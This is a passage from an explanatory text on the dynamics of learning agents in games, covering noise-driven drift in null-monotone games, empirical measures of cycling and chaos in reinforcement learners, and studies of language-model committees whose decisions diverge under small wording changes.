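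The guarantee also fails in *null-monotone* games, where the left side of the inequality is always zero. If player 1 earns $-xy$ and player 2 earns $xy$, gradient learners circle the equilibrium at a constant distance when there is no noise. With noise of size $\sigma$ in each player's slope, their average squared distance from it grows by $2\sigma^2$ per unit of time. The random pushes towards and away from the equilibrium cancel on average, but a sideways push always increases the distance. Play may come closer by chance, but the expected time until it does is infinite. If actions are bounded, play drifts towards the extremes.

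Lotidis and colleagues prove a weaker form of this drift in discrete time, without estimating how long it takes. They don't prove what happens in games that fall between the two classes, but they expect play to wander in the directions without a pull.

No game with a payoff table and mixed strategies can be strongly monotone, because its matrix of derivatives has zeros along the diagonal, as in Hart and Mas-Colell's proof. If learning is pulled towards equilibrium in one direction, it must therefore be pushed away in another. Exploration can make learning strongly monotone. In a two-player zero-sum game, smooth Q-learning with exploration rate $T$ satisfies the strong monotonicity inequality with $\mu = T$.

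### Do real learners follow the equations?

Learners that explore, sample their rewards and use neural networks depart from the noise-free equations in several ways at once. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which a journal published in 2026, tracked the parameters of individual learners during training. They used four measures:

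- the spread of the parameters late in training
- the Lyapunov exponent, which is positive if nearby paths separate exponentially
- the *correlation dimension*, which is about 0 for a fixed point, about 1 for a closed loop and often a fraction above 1 for chaos
- *recurrence plots*, which mark the pairs of times at which the parameters were nearly the same

They tested four two-player games and Simple Spread, in which three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding. With small learning rates, simple Q-learners and policy-gradient learners stayed close to the replicator dynamic. Deep Q-learners were less predictable, and in matching pennies their cycles grew outwards, much like those of MWU with finite steps. The table gives averages over eight training runs.

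| Environment | Spread | Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Matching pennies | 2.35 | 0.039 | 1.15 |
| Stag hunt | 0.55 | about 0 | 0.63 |
| Chicken | 0.12 | about 0 | 0.76 |
| Simple Spread | 0.96 | about 0 | 0.44 |

The contrast between matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma fits the theory. (The printed payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma make sense only as costs or with the action labels swapped, but one action is dominant either way.) Rudd-Jones and colleagues think that noise keeps the agents in Simple Spread moving in a *quasi-cycle*, an irregular oscillation that would die out without the noise.

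The evidence for chaos is weaker. By the paper's criteria, the positive exponent in matching pennies would point to chaos, but Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret it as cycling. Noise can also drive nearby paths apart, so the estimate alone is not enough to distinguish chaos from noise. They describe the recurrence plot for one of the four settings they compared in matching pennies as showing the beginnings of chaos.

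Deep Q-learners in matching pennies reached a fixed point when they gradually stopped exploring, but they cycled when they kept choosing a small share of actions at random. The theoretical result that exploration stops cycling in smooth Q-learning therefore does not automatically hold for other ways of exploring.

### Evidence from language models

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that they knew of no observations of chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. Harmful feedback between automated agents does occur, however. Their main example is the flash crash of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. This shows that fast automated agents can amplify a disturbance, but not that their dynamics are chaotic.

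The closest later evidence comes from *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), in which committees of five language models debated policy scenarios for 20 rounds and chose among three options. The researchers removed all randomness from the computation, so that repeated runs were identical, and then changed the wording or formatting of each scenario without changing its meaning. Across 12 scenarios, the preferences of committees given different versions generally moved further apart as the debate went on, and the final recommendation often changed. Committees whose members judged independently were often less sensitive to wording.

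They also ran committees on commercial services, where the same prompt can give different results even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. For one scenario, they measured how fast repeated runs diverged.

| Committee | Growth in distance per round | Rounds to double |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no roles | 2.2% | 31 |
| Same model, assigned roles | 5.4% | 13 |
| Mixed models, no roles | 9.5% | 7 |
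| Mixed models, assigned roles | 5.2% | 13 |

Showing members only the last three arguments instead of the last 15 slowed the separation in all four scenarios tested. This suggests that reusing earlier arguments amplifies small differences.

Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos. They fitted the growth rates over only 18 rounds, too few for the difference to double even once in the slowest case. Differences can also grow without chaos. In the door game, a tiny difference between the robots' starting probabilities grows, yet both robots settle. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that discussions between models settle within the range spanned by beliefs inferred for each agent. A committee could settle and still be sensitive to wording if the wording affects where it settles.

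*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) finds that rounding errors inside a single language model can greatly change its output for some inputs, so the instability need not begin with the interaction between models. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that even if a committee's discussion can be replayed exactly, a small change might still send it down a different branch. It does not claim that such branching is unique to committees or that every branch changes the decision.

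In these experiments, the models' parameters stay fixed and only the text changes, so the experiments do not test whether frontier models would become chaotic if they kept learning from each other's behaviour.
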